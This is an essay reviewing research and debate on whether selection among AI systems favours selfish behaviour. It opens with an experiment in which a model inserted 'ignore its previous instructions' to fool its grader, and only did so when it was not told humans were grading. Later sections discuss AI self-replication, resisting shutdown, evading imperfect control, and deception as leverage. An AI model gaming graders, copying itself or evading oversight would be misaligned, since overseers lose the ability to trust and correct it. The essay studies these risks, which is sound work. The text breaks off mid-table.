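In one of their own experiments, which they classify under security, training strengthened a bad habit. They fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Llama 2 7B, on text that mentioned how to trick language models with hidden instructions, then gave it a task graded by another model. Llama sometimes told the grader to ignore its previous instructions and received an absurdly high score. When they trained it on the grader's scores, these attempts quickly became more common. It never tried the trick when told that humans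 would do the grading. The experiment supports the claim that a flawed grader rewards cheating, but the cheating became more common within one model, not across a population.

The chapter's most useful suggestion is to measure how intense selection is. For AI, this would mean measuring how quickly users adopt and abandon agents and how quickly developers replace them. Biologists and game theorists already estimate the intensity of selection in other populations, and AI systems change fast enough for tests to take much less time. Hammond and colleagues, like Hendrycks, do not estimate the intensity of selection, but they do treat it as something to find out.

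Their report has drawn less criticism than *Gradual Disempowerment*, perhaps because it predicts less. The researcher Eric Drexler had argued that developers could easily prevent collusion by restricting how AIs communicate and giving them different training data and goals. Hammond and colleagues reply that very few people have tested whether this works. They also concede that most of the risks they describe had not yet appeared, that they almost entirely left out the benefits of having many AIs, and that groups of advanced agents were still rare.

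### Shared ground and shared people

Both groups argue that making each AI do what its owner wants would not be enough to keep people safe, and both complain that researchers have concentrated on single systems. Hammond and colleagues study how AI agents may fight, collude or deceive, and look for examples on a modest scale. Kulveit and colleagues study whole institutions and argue that a catastrophe is possible. They think people could be disempowered even if AIs are polite and obedient, and even "without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities".

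The two reports are connected, so they are not independent signs of a revival. Kulveit led the chapter on emergent agency in *Multi-Agent Risks*, which cites *Gradual Disempowerment* on loss of control. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh advised on every section of *Multi-Agent Risks* and had already published a separate argument that many smaller AI disruptions could add up to a catastrophe. David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, had written with Critch in 2020 about the risks of handing decisions to many AI systems.

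*Multi-Agent Risks* has 44 authors, who did not necessarily agree with all of it. The Anh Han, who helped lead the chapter on selection, works on evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population. Han was already using it to model races between AI developers before 2022. The number of authors is therefore little evidence of how many researchers had come to accept selection arguments.

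### From 2023 to 2025

The Center for AI Safety did the most to spread Hendrycks's version. It began in 2022 with the stated aim of reducing AI's risks to society as a whole. Its early funders included FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November, and the foundation Open Philanthropy, which gave it about $5 million that month.

Hendrycks did not yet put evolution at the centre in 2021, when he listed the unsolved problems in machine-learning safety as robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. In an appendix to the 2023 paper, he contrasted the older fear of a fanatical optimiser that "destroys us" with evolutionary forces that "erode us".

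*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* put this argument into a general survey three months later. The survey divides catastrophic risks into malicious use, AI races, organisational failures and rogue AIs, and discusses evolution in the part on races. It names a failure to stop such races as the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. One passage anticipates *Gradual Disempowerment* by a year and a half, describing people who hand over one task after another in "a gradual slide into dependence" until they no longer know how to run their own civilisation. The passage attributes this slide to convenience rather than selection.

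The *Overview* cites the Ford Pinto and OpenAI as evidence that competition damages safety. Ford rushed the Pinto to market with a petrol tank that could explode in a collision. OpenAI started as a nonprofit and took on a profit-making structure in 2019 to keep up with better-funded rivals. Both are good examples of competition changing what a company does, but no careful company went out of business in either case. A jury also found Ford liable for deaths and injuries, and selection would have to act faster than this kind of correction.

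The argument then entered teaching. In slides for a course on machine-learning safety, Hendrycks (2024) called some misalignment "inevitable given natural selection". The longest chapter of his textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024), spends 84 pages on collective action problems, while the safety of single systems gets 61. The chapter's online summary, *Collective Action Problems*, warns that making individual AIs reliable will not remove all the risks. The summary of its section on selection, *Evolutionary Pressures*, tells students to expect "selfish" AI systems by default and asks them to apply Lewontin's conditions. These conditions are easy to teach, but students can apply them without asking how strong selection is or whether developers can correct what it favours.

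The Cooperative AI Foundation is older, and started in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a grant-maker, to support research on making advanced AI better at cooperating. The research programme predates the foundation. Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out the open problems of cooperative AI in 2020. In the same year, Jesse Clifton, one of the organisers of *Multi-Agent Risks*, published a research agenda on conflict between powerful AIs for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent suffering on a vast scale. In 2019, David Manheim had already described ways in which groups of AI systems fail.

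Kulveit's group, Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS), announced itself at Charles University in Prague in June 2022. It set out to study systems made up of many people and AIs, because most alignment work dealt with a single person and a single AI.

All three organisations existed before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so none of them can have been founded in response to chatbots, the leak of LLaMA or the GPT-4o episode. Later events could still have affected what they published. *Multi-Agent Risks* grew out of conversations with the British government's AI safety taskforce in 2023, and some of its case studies came from a hackathon the same year. By then governments wanted advice on AI risk, and the foundation had the money and researchers to provide it.

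But the founders of cooperative AI were mainly interested in helping agents cooperate, and selection entered their programme later, as one of seven risk factors. Hendrycks's paper probably helped bring it in, since Hammond and colleagues cite it, but Han's evolutionary game theory offered a separate route to selection.

The two reports soon influenced other lists of risks. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that sorts risks from many publications, now has a category for multi-agent risks, which includes "selection pressures that reward problematic behaviours". The category lists the same three failure modes and seven factors as Hammond and colleagues, so it must have been added in a later revision. It repeats their judgment without adding evidence.

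In its 2026 research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences cites *Multi-Agent Risks* on the dangers of interacting AIs and *Gradual Disempowerment* on preserving human agency. It also invites proposals on how training environments produce traits such as coerciveness, which is close to a question about selection. Grants for such work may keep the subject going after 2026, but they came too late to have started it.

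### Competition in international reports

Reports written for governments discuss competition more readily than selection. The first full International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in January 2025, the same month as *Gradual Disempowerment*. The report describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI and stop supervising it properly, partly because of competitive pressure. The 2026 edition warns that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk. In these passages, competition changes people's decisions, and the argument does not depend on careless companies replacing careful ones.

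More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to a companion document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* by Casper and Mindermann (2026). It treats competition as something rivals can partly set aside. Just as Boeing and Airbus share information about air safety, AI companies could cooperate on tests and standards that give nobody much of an advantage. If that is right, much safety work puts a company at little competitive disadvantage, and selection against such work should be weak.

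The *Singapore Consensus* recommends attacking groups of agents in tests to see how they fail, and makes "multi-agent stability" one of ten principles for managing AI agents. It describes methods for multi-agent systems as less mature than some others. Its summary sorts research priorities into seven policy areas, including cyberattacks, open-weight models and loss of control. None is about which AI systems people copy or keep, although one covers sycophancy. Hendrycks and Alan Chan both contributed, so the drafters had access to people who knew the selection argument well.

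## The dispute over evolvable AI among biologists and philosophers

Biologists and philosophers of biology have addressed selection among AIs much more directly than government reports have. Their dispute began with Hendrycks's 2023 paper and is mostly about whether it matters who does the selecting, which Lewontin's conditions leave open.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry had always thought natural selection was the most likely source of selfishness, so Hendrycks's claim that it already acts on AI alarmed him. In a blog post called *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry recalls setting out to disprove the claim. Simon Friederich, a philosopher who worried much more about AI than Boudry did, joined as co-author, and *Philosophical Studies* published their paper of the same name in 2025.

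### More and less Darwinian

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they note that dog breeding does too. To tell such cases apart, *The Selfish Machine* borrows a scheme from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who places populations in a multidimensional "Darwinian space". Populations that evolve through small random mutations and accurate copying are the paradigm cases. Empires, which grow without reproducing, are marginal, and so are most computer viruses, which multiply without mutating. Boudry and Friederich think AI is also some way from the paradigm cases.

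| Dimension | Typical evolution in nature | AI development so far |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Small, undirected changes | Often large changes that engineers plan |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Also from competitors, through shared research and code |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

In "The Selfish Machine?", Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object mainly to how Dan Hendrycks uses the term "natural selection." They accuse him of using it in a broad sense to show that it applies to AI, and then in a narrow sense, in which nobody chooses, to predict that AI will be selfish. They argue that only blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures. Breeders, for example, have made most dogs meek by keeping aggressive ones from reproducing.

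In this argument, domestication means human control over reproduction, not tameness. House cats mostly choose their own mates, so they are only partly domesticated, while an army that bred AIs to kill efficiently would have domesticated them completely. The argument therefore shows only that an AI's traits will depend on what its breeders want, not that AI will be safe.

Boudry and Friederich don't think market competition changes this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers insist on it. The security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy, so selection among firms did favour safety in that case. But a plane crash is public and no passenger wants one, whereas many users liked GPT-4o's flattery. Domestication can spread faults that buyers enjoy, even though it removes those they notice and dislike. Boudry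 and Friederich also concede that engineers understand aircraft much better than they do AI models.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AIs copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations, some would probably evolve a drive to dominate and would resist shutdown. Such AIs would have gone feral, like domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. Boudry and Friederich suggest that even then, very intelligent AIs might plan their successors rather than leave them to blind selection. But if many AIs each plan their successors, the plans that lead to the most copies will still become the most common, whether or not any AI planned for that.

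### What selection acts on

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, also compared AI to domestic animals, apparently independently of Boudry and Friederich. Animals that fail to stay alive leave no descendants, so all animal abilities evolved in the service of survival and reproduction. AI developers instead select parameters that reduce errors on training tasks, architectures that learn efficiently, and datasets and training methods that produce useful behaviour. None of these criteria rewards a system for continuing to exist.

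Many AI products combine several systems. One application may call on dozens of models for a few moments each, so there is no lasting individual to preserve. Drexler concludes that AIs respond to requests by default and have no drives of their own, however intelligent they become.

Drexler still expects trouble, because selecting AIs to please people could damage people's judgment and independence, much as social media did by giving users what held their attention. Models also learn from human writing how people seek power and cling to life, and can imitate this in some contexts. In a footnote, Drexler adds that economic pressure on companies and their AIs might also help produce self-preserving behaviour, and warns "beware!". Critch's production web starts from the same kind of economic pressure.

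Drexler's list covers model development better than what happens to models afterwards. GPT-4o, for example, stayed available longer because paying customers missed it, although nobody had trained it to stay in use.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences on 20 April 2026. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, and Szathmáry wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995) with John Maynard Smith. Müller and colleagues define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. They consider evolvability a more important threshold than human-level intelligence, because simple organisms can exploit clever ones. The rabies virus, for example, has no brain but changes the behaviour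 of mammals in ways that help it spread.

Their breeder scenario closely resembles what Boudry and Friederich call domestication. Programmers have bred software for decades. A recent example is Promptbreeder, which uses repeated variation and selection to improve the instructions people give to language models. AutoML-Zero started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered some of the main ideas of machine learning.

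In the ecosystem scenario, whatever spreads best comes to dominate. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes the main example, Tierra, a digital world that the biologist Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. Small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved that left out the resource-intensive copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. Hosts then became resistant, and other programs began to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs appeared later, and cheats took advantage of them.

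Tierra is good evidence that cheating can evolve without intelligence or bad intentions. It is not evidence that AI will end up in conditions where this can happen, because Ray gave the programs the ability to copy themselves at the start. In April 2026, Müller and colleagues thought AI still lacked important requirements for evolution: no known agent could fully replicate itself, people supplied all the computers and power, and companies' deployment rules limited how far AI could evolve.

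If AI did start to evolve, they expect it to evolve much faster than living things do. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the strength he gains from his work, but an AI can store what it learns in its parameters, or in an adapter, and pass it on to every copy. Developers can also merge improvements from separate lines of AI. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that a language model might even work out which abilities it needs to survive and then find the code for them. In Lo and Zhao's model, adaptation by selection alone can take arbitrarily long, so such shortcuts would matter a great deal.

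Boudry and Friederich also mention planned changes and borrowing between lineages, but treat them as reasons to call AI evolution less Darwinian. It could still be dangerous, just as a germ that designed its own mutations would be very dangerous despite being a poor example of Darwinian evolution.

### Whether control has to be perfect

Müller and colleagues want people to approve any step by which an AI deploys or hosts itself, track adapters and merged models as if they were genetic material, and routinely test for deception. Above all, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they want centralised human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". They argue that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

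For example, suppose 1,000 copies of an AI are loose, and each attempts ten new copies per round. Defenders delete the originals after each round and catch 95% of the new copies. Each AI then leaves half a successor on average, and the population dies out. If defenders catch only 80% of a variant's copies, each leaves two successors on average, and the variant spreads. Without any defence, the originals and all their copies would survive, and both types would multiply elevenfold each round. The variant therefore has an advantage only because of the defence.

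But the variant has to appear before the others are gone. In this example the ordinary AIs make about 20,000 attempts in total. If one attempt in a million produces the evasive variant, there is about a 2% chance that any appear. If one in a thousand does, about 20 appear and four of them get past the defenders. So imperfect control can be enough when it is strong and evasive variants are rare. Doctors rely on similar reasoning when they treat HIV with several drugs at once, because few viruses resist all of them. The demand for absolute control is much easier to defend if AIs can redesign themselves, since evasive variants would then be common.

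Boudry accepts that feral AIs would be hard to eliminate, and notes that people have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox. But he expects a long arms race instead of a catastrophe, as with computer viruses, which have troubled defenders for decades without a disaster. The comparison is weaker than it seems. *The Selfish Machine* itself classes most computer viruses as replicators that don't mutate, so decades of coping with them are limited evidence of how well people would cope with replicators that evolve.

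### Breeding for intelligence

Boudry replied to the PNAS paper in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* soon after the paper appeared. The title refers to Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who cannot stop an enchanted broom from fetching water and splits it into two brooms that both keep fetching it. Boudry published a magazine version in Quillette in May, then a condensed version as a commentary in PNAS.

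Much of the disagreement is about how close AI has come to the ecosystem scenario. Müller and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. Boudry points out that the tests are standard programming problems chosen by people, so people still determine which agents have offspring. This seems right, since the system automates a breeder's work but still selects by criteria that people set.

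Müller and colleagues have a better objection to the comparison with livestock. Farmers bred cows for milk, which doesn't affect whether a cow can escape, but developers breed AI for intelligence, which may well affect whether an AI can. Boudry answers that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. But chess programs can only choose moves, so they had little opportunity to become harder to control.

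Agents that use tools provide a fairer test. GPT-6.1 Astra was more skilled and less obedient, which fits what Müller and colleagues fear, while OpenAI's decision not to release it fits Boudry's account of domestication. One case can't show which tendency is stronger, but researchers could find out by running the same tests of honesty and obedience on many successive models, including the ones that companies dropped.

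They also disagree about open-weight models, which have no single breeder. In a passage Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues warn that companies may select for docility while downstream platforms select for engagement or the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers and dog owners bred animals without a common plan, and that their different tastes made it less likely that one type would take over. The family trees of models on Hugging Face only partly support this. Many people modified the models, but their changes to licences and languages tended to go in the same direction.

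Boudry adds that an AI bred to be addictive would be like a cigarette, which is harmful because companies want profits, not because of blind evolution. This part of the disagreement is about words, since the AI would be just as addictive whether it was called "domesticated" or "selfish."

### Testing only outward behaviour

On 2 July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered the commentary in *Reply to Boudry*. They argued that even breeding can go wrong, because people will judge increasingly complex AIs by their outward behaviour (their phenotype). Tests of behaviour can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures.

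The statistics of testing support this view. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, a model handling a billion requests a day would fail 300,000 times a day. A practical number of tests can rule out common faults, but ruling out a fault that occurs once in a billion requests would take about three billion tests.

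Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this is a risk but disputes that it is new. For thousands of years, breeders chose dogs by their looks and behaviour without knowing anything about genes. *The Selfish Machine* had mentioned crops, including some potatoes, that unexpectedly turned poisonous. However, breeding was safe enough partly because its mistakes stayed small, since a dog with a hidden fault can bite only the people near it. A company may run the same faulty model for hundreds of millions of users at once. Better methods of inspecting models' internals would reduce this disagreement because developers would no longer have to rely on behaviour alone.

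### Deception as leverage

Müller and colleagues also argued that deception gives AIs leverage over people, whether the deception evolved or came from training. An AI could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including copying itself with heritable differences.

Boudry thinks people misuse the word "deception" when they apply it to language models. A moth whose wings mimic something else deceives predators, and its genes leave more copies as a result. According to Boudry, a language model in use doesn't benefit this way, because its spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. It produces deceitful text because people wrote such text, just as it can declare its love in a romantic story.

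This settles less than Boudry suggests. If a model that merely imitates a con artist obtains somebody's password, that is enough for Müller and colleagues' argument about leverage. How a model treats users also sometimes affects its spread. The HH version of GPT-4o, for example, was probably released partly because it flattered users.

Boudry's point about evolution is stronger. A Darwinian account requires deceptive models to leave more descendants than honest ones over many generations, but developers usually try to train deception out when they find it. Companies could test whether they succeed by recording how deceptive each candidate model was and which candidates they kept.

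### How near the danger is

Müller and colleagues wrote that AI systems had already replicated themselves without explicit prompting and had made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. In April, they had thought no known agent could fully replicate itself. Part of the difference probably lies in what they count as full replication, since one of the two studies they cite dates from March 2025. Zhou and Freeman's tests showed that even a complete copy may depend on simplified conditions.

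They don't claim that these copies resulted from evolution, only that such abilities could lead to the ecosystem scenario. Measuring how many lasting copies each AI makes, on average, outside the laboratory before somebody shuts it down would help show how near that scenario is. If the average is above one, the population grows, and selection can begin if the copies differ in heritable ways. If it is below one, the population dies out unless a better variant appears in time.

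It would also help to know how long selection takes to produce a drive for dominance. Boudry wrote in one essay that this would take thousands of generations, and in the other that it would take millions, without deriving either figure. The difference matters because, at one generation an hour, ten thousand generations would take just over a year, but a million would take 114 years. Experiments with digital organisms could narrow the range, although programs as simple as Tierra's may not reveal much about language models.

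An argument about COVID-19 added little to the dispute. Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", and Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people knew how new diseases reach humans and could have regulated the risks in advance, though Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes.

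### Precaution and thresholds

The dispute rests on a disagreement about what to do while the facts are uncertain. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want policy to address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse.

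Boudry objects that the principle tends to leave out what people lose by going without a technology. His examples include nuclear power, which he thinks would have prevented many deaths from air pollution. But he is open to a narrower rule against irreversible catastrophes and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

No experiment can settle how much risk is acceptable, but in practice the two sides are closer than their arguments suggest. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would do little harm, because few people have a legitimate use for them. Complete central control over AI reproduction would do far more harm, since it is hard to see how anyone could still publish open-weight models. Justifying that harm would require evidence that ordinary copying by people is likely to lead to the ecosystem scenario.

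Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, tried to make the distinction between breeders and ecosystems usable for regulators. Their letter to PNAS, published on 10 July, proposes checking each AI system for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances without human help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It can produce variants, for instance by rewriting or retraining itself.
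- Rewards, markets or attempts to evade control favour some variants over others.
- It has access to the outside world, such as web browsers or cloud computers.

Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep records of descent, as breeders do. They could not release agents that obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves unsupervised, and each variant would need a revocable signature.

The checklist is more practical than a general warning, but most of its thresholds are prohibitions without a measured quantity. Many commercial agents already have memories, compete in a market and use browsers, so the checklist would distinguish dangerous systems from ordinary ones mainly by whether they can copy themselves. The records would also contain little about people who modify downloaded models in private.

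### Old theory and new facts

The biologists cite parasites, resistant bacteria and Tierra as reasons to expect selfishness in an ecosystem, an argument they could have made in the 1990s. Their claim that the danger may come soon depends on recent developments in AI, including self-improving coding agents and the tests of self-replication. Without these developments, they could warn only about the distant future.

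*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, a biologist's essay from July 2022, argued that computers could not evolve to succeed humans unless they learned to replicate entirely without human help while getting better at it. This was a reason for calm in 2022, but four years later Müller and colleagues treated much the same condition as a reason for alarm because they thought AI was getting close to meeting it. The change is some of the better evidence that selection arguments have lasted because of facts and not just fashion.

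Other biologists considered whether people and their AI devices could come to evolve as one unit. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, from 2023, suggested that this could happen if parents passed copies of what their devices had learned to their children. Paul Rainey developed the idea further with Michael Hochberg, and the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares it to the ancient merger of two microbes that produced complex cells. The idea extends an existing theory to a new case and doesn't depend on competition between AI companies.

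The PNAS exchange came too late to have started the revival, and it was heavily influenced by Hendrycks. Boudry and Friederich wrote their paper to answer him, while Müller and colleagues cite him to support their argument about breeding. Müller and colleagues also find it alarming that an AI safety expert's intuition "converges" with their own. But they had consulted Hendrycks's paper by November 2025, five months before publishing theirs, so the agreement is not independent.

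## Experiments and models of selection among AI agents

Argument alone could not settle the dispute in PNAS, which Pilgrim and colleagues cite as a reason for collecting data. They published their experiment in October 2026. An earlier experiment, on cooperation among agents, dates from December 2024. Two more mathematical models of the kind Cowen had asked for appeared in April and November 2026.

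All this work came after selection arguments had regained standing, so it cannot have caused their return. The arguments influenced the work instead, since the papers describing the October experiment and both models cite Hendrycks's 2023 paper. The results are still relevant to whether the arguments are right.

### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues set up markets of twenty agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one kind of market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, errors cost nothing, but each token of output (a word or piece of a word) cost 1.

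Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace each one, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation". Nobody told Claude which prompts were making money or why. The researchers ran each kind of market ten times, along with ten runs of a neutral condition without money.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round → last | Tokens per answer | Founding lineages left, out of 20 |
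|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

The agents inherited prompts written in plain English, so readers can see what evolved. Late prompts in the markets with fines included "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token markets included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word".

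Agents adapted quickly because the rules were harsh. In the markets with fines, a right answer earned 100 units and a wrong one lost a net 400, so an agent needed four right answers to make up for each wrong one. At the starting accuracy of 37%, the average agent lost 215 units a round and would go bankrupt within five rounds. These markets replaced only 18 or 19 agents per run, fewer than they had started with, yet accuracy rose by 57 percentage points.

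The token markets were still adapting when the experiment ended. An agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer, but the final average was 160, so the average agent was still losing money.

### An unpriced trait

Accuracy collapsed in the token markets, although no rule rewarded wrong answers. Claude does better at arithmetic when it writes out the steps, so a prompt that makes it write less also makes it less accurate. The correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral condition, so selection did not create the link.

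The Price equation explains why such a link is enough. Let t be an agent's token use and a its accuracy, and suppose that relative growth falls in a straight line as token use rises:

w/w̄ = 1 − b·(t − t̄)

The effect of selection on accuracy is then

Cov(w/w̄, a) = −b·Cov(t, a)

which is negative whenever wordier agents are more accurate. With a correlation of 0.82, accuracy falls by 0.82 standard deviations for each standard deviation that selection takes off token use. Animal breeders run into the same problem when they select for one trait and change another that comes with it.

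This makes AI agents harder to control through prices, because nobody has a list of which traits go together. Pilgrim and colleagues mention the finding that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. The pressure in the token markets is realistic, since companies do charge for tokens and limit them. The customers are less realistic, because they kept paying for wrong answers. People might do that when they can't or don't check an answer, but it is an odd assumption about arithmetic.

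### What changes without selection

A language model that rewrites prompts may tend to produce certain kinds of prompt whether or not they make money. Pilgrim and colleagues measured this bias with the neutral condition, in which they removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. The covariance term in the Price equation then averages zero, so any steady change must come from the rewriting.

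Accuracy in the neutral runs rose from 38% to 67%. This rise was not significant after correcting for the study's twelve significance tests (p = 0.117). But with only ten runs, an increase of 29 points is too large to dismiss, and Pilgrim and colleagues accept that the rewriting may have somewhat favoured longer and more careful work.

Selection is still the best explanation for the changes in accuracy in the two markets. Final accuracy was 94% in the markets with fines and 10% in the token markets, both significantly different from the neutral 67% (p = 0.041 and p = 0.005). The evidence is stronger for the token markets, because accuracy fell there despite any upward bias from rewriting. In the markets with fines, that bias may account for part of the rise, but those markets replaced fewer than half as many agents as the neutral runs did, so the bias had less opportunity to build up.

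In the neutral runs, random removal alone cut twenty founding lineages to fewer than seven, so a population that descends from a few ancestors, like many of the models on Hugging Face, has not necessarily undergone selection. In eight of the ten token market runs, however, every agent at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs.

### From the laboratory to real markets

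The experiment shows that an unwanted trait can spread among language-model agents when none of them plans or knows about the competition. It gives little idea of how strong selection is elsewhere. The researchers used one model and one kind of problem, and in a pilot they adjusted the rewriting instruction, the number of agents and the number of rounds. They designed the rules to meet Lewontin's conditions. Nobody in the experiment could fix an agent's prompt, whereas a company in a real market could do so if it noticed its agent getting sums wrong.

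The markets fall between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios. People wrote the rules, as breeders do, but they never looked at a prompt and decided whether to keep it. Much commercial selection may work this way, with managers cancelling whatever loses money and copying whatever earns it without asking how it works.

An agent that gives worthless answers cheaply counts as selfish under Hendrycks's broad definition because it spreads at its customers' expense, but it is very different from an AI that deceives people to gain power. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a closer case, an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bidding for contracts began to misrepresent their abilities and won more work. However, each agent revised its own instructions. As in El and Zou's training for audience approval, the behaviour changed without one agent's descendants displacing another's.

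### Cooperation across ten generations

Selection can also favour traits that people want. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve agents play a game about generosity. Each agent started with 10 units. In each of twelve rounds, half of the agents could give some of their units to a partner, who received twice the amount given. All the agents gain if they all give, but an individual agent does best by keeping its units while others give.

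No two agents met twice, so an agent could benefit from being generous only through its reputation. Donors saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, and what the recipient's partner in that round had given before that. After the game, the six richest agents stayed on, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

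Cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It declined slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o, and rose and then fell sharply in several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The first generation seems to have mattered a lot. Average gifts started at 50% or more in the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, and at 44% and 47% in the other two, but five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

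Letting agents pay to punish one another widened the gap between models. Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer on average, while Gemini agents punished in 14% and ended up much poorer.

It is unclear how much of this was selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, so cooperation may have grown because Claude tends to write generous strategies. Vallinder and Hughes had no neutral condition to test this. They did find that survivors were increasingly generous compared with the agents that dropped out in six generations of the best Claude run and two generations of the best GPT-4o run. They had also told the agents the rules, including that the best-performing half would survive, so some of the change may have come from planning. Pilgrim and colleagues designed their experiment to exclude both explanations.

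The two experiments count against any general claim about what selection favours. Vallinder and Hughes got different results from different models under the same rule, and Pilgrim and colleagues got opposite results when they changed the rule but not the model. Anyone forecasting that competition will make AIs selfish therefore needs to specify both the market and the kind of AI.

These experiments were also cheap. A run of the cooperation game cost $10.21 with Claude and 9 cents with Gemini. Researchers were already using language models to breed prompts in 2023, so they could probably have done similar work when Hendrycks's paper came out. They seem mainly to have lacked interest in the question, and the selection arguments helped create that interest.

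### Helping people as insurance

Vallinder and Hughes studied whether AIs would cooperate with each other. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT, examines when selection would favour AIs that help people.

In the model, selection favours AIs that help people only if those AIs get more in return than AIs that don't help. It is not enough that AIs depend on people. Suppose an AI's work makes people richer, and they can then support more AIs. Competing AIs that did nothing for people share this benefit, while only the helpful one bears the burden of helping.

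In the model, AI copies that help people can benefit after a breakdown. Copies of an AI share parameters, software and data centres, so a single fault or shutdown can affect them all in the same cycle of training and deployment. How many recover depends partly on people. If people restore the copies that have helped them, helping is a slight disadvantage in normal times but makes a copy more likely to recover after a breakdown.

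For example, suppose each cycle has a 20% chance of such a failure. In a normal cycle, a self-directed instance spends all its resources on copying itself and leaves 2 successors, while a helpful one spends a quarter of its resources helping people and leaves 1.5. In a failure, the lineage can restore only 0.2 successors per instance by itself. A self-directed instance gets no more than that, but people restore another 0.8 for each helpful instance, for a total of 1.0.

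If a proportion f of the instances help, the lineage multiplies by 2 − 0.5f in a normal cycle and by 0.2 + 0.8f in a failure. Growth compounds, so the long-run rate is the average of the logarithms:

G(f) = 0.8·ln(2 − 0.5f) + 0.2·ln(0.2 + 0.8f)

The slope is zero where 0.4/(2 − 0.5f) = 0.16/(0.2 + 0.8f), which gives f = 0.6. Growth is fastest when 60% of behaviour is helpful.

| Behaviour of the lineage | Normal cycle | Failure | Total growth over four normal cycles and one failure |
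|---|---|---|---|
| Never helps | × 2 | × 0.2 | × 3.2 |
| Helps 60% of the time | × 1.7 | × 0.68 | × 5.7 |
| Always helps | × 1.5 | × 1.0 | × 5.1 |

Self-directed instances average 1.64 successors per cycle, against 1.4 for helpful ones. They lose in the long run because one failure cancels more than two doublings. After fifty cycles with ten failures, a lineage that mixed the two would be about three times as large as one that always helped and about 300 times as large as one that never did.

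### How the insurance fails

People may not know which instances have helped them. Let s be the probability that they restore a helpful instance and 1 − s the probability that they restore a self-directed one by mistake. With failure probability p and cost c, the proportion of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)·(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)·(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

where h_A is what the lineage can restore by itself and h_H is what people add. If the result is negative, selection favours no help at all. In the example, the terms are 0.8, 0 and 0.2. The next table keeps the other numbers from the example and varies people's accuracy and the lineage's autonomy.

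| People's accuracy (s) | Lineage restores 0 by itself | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
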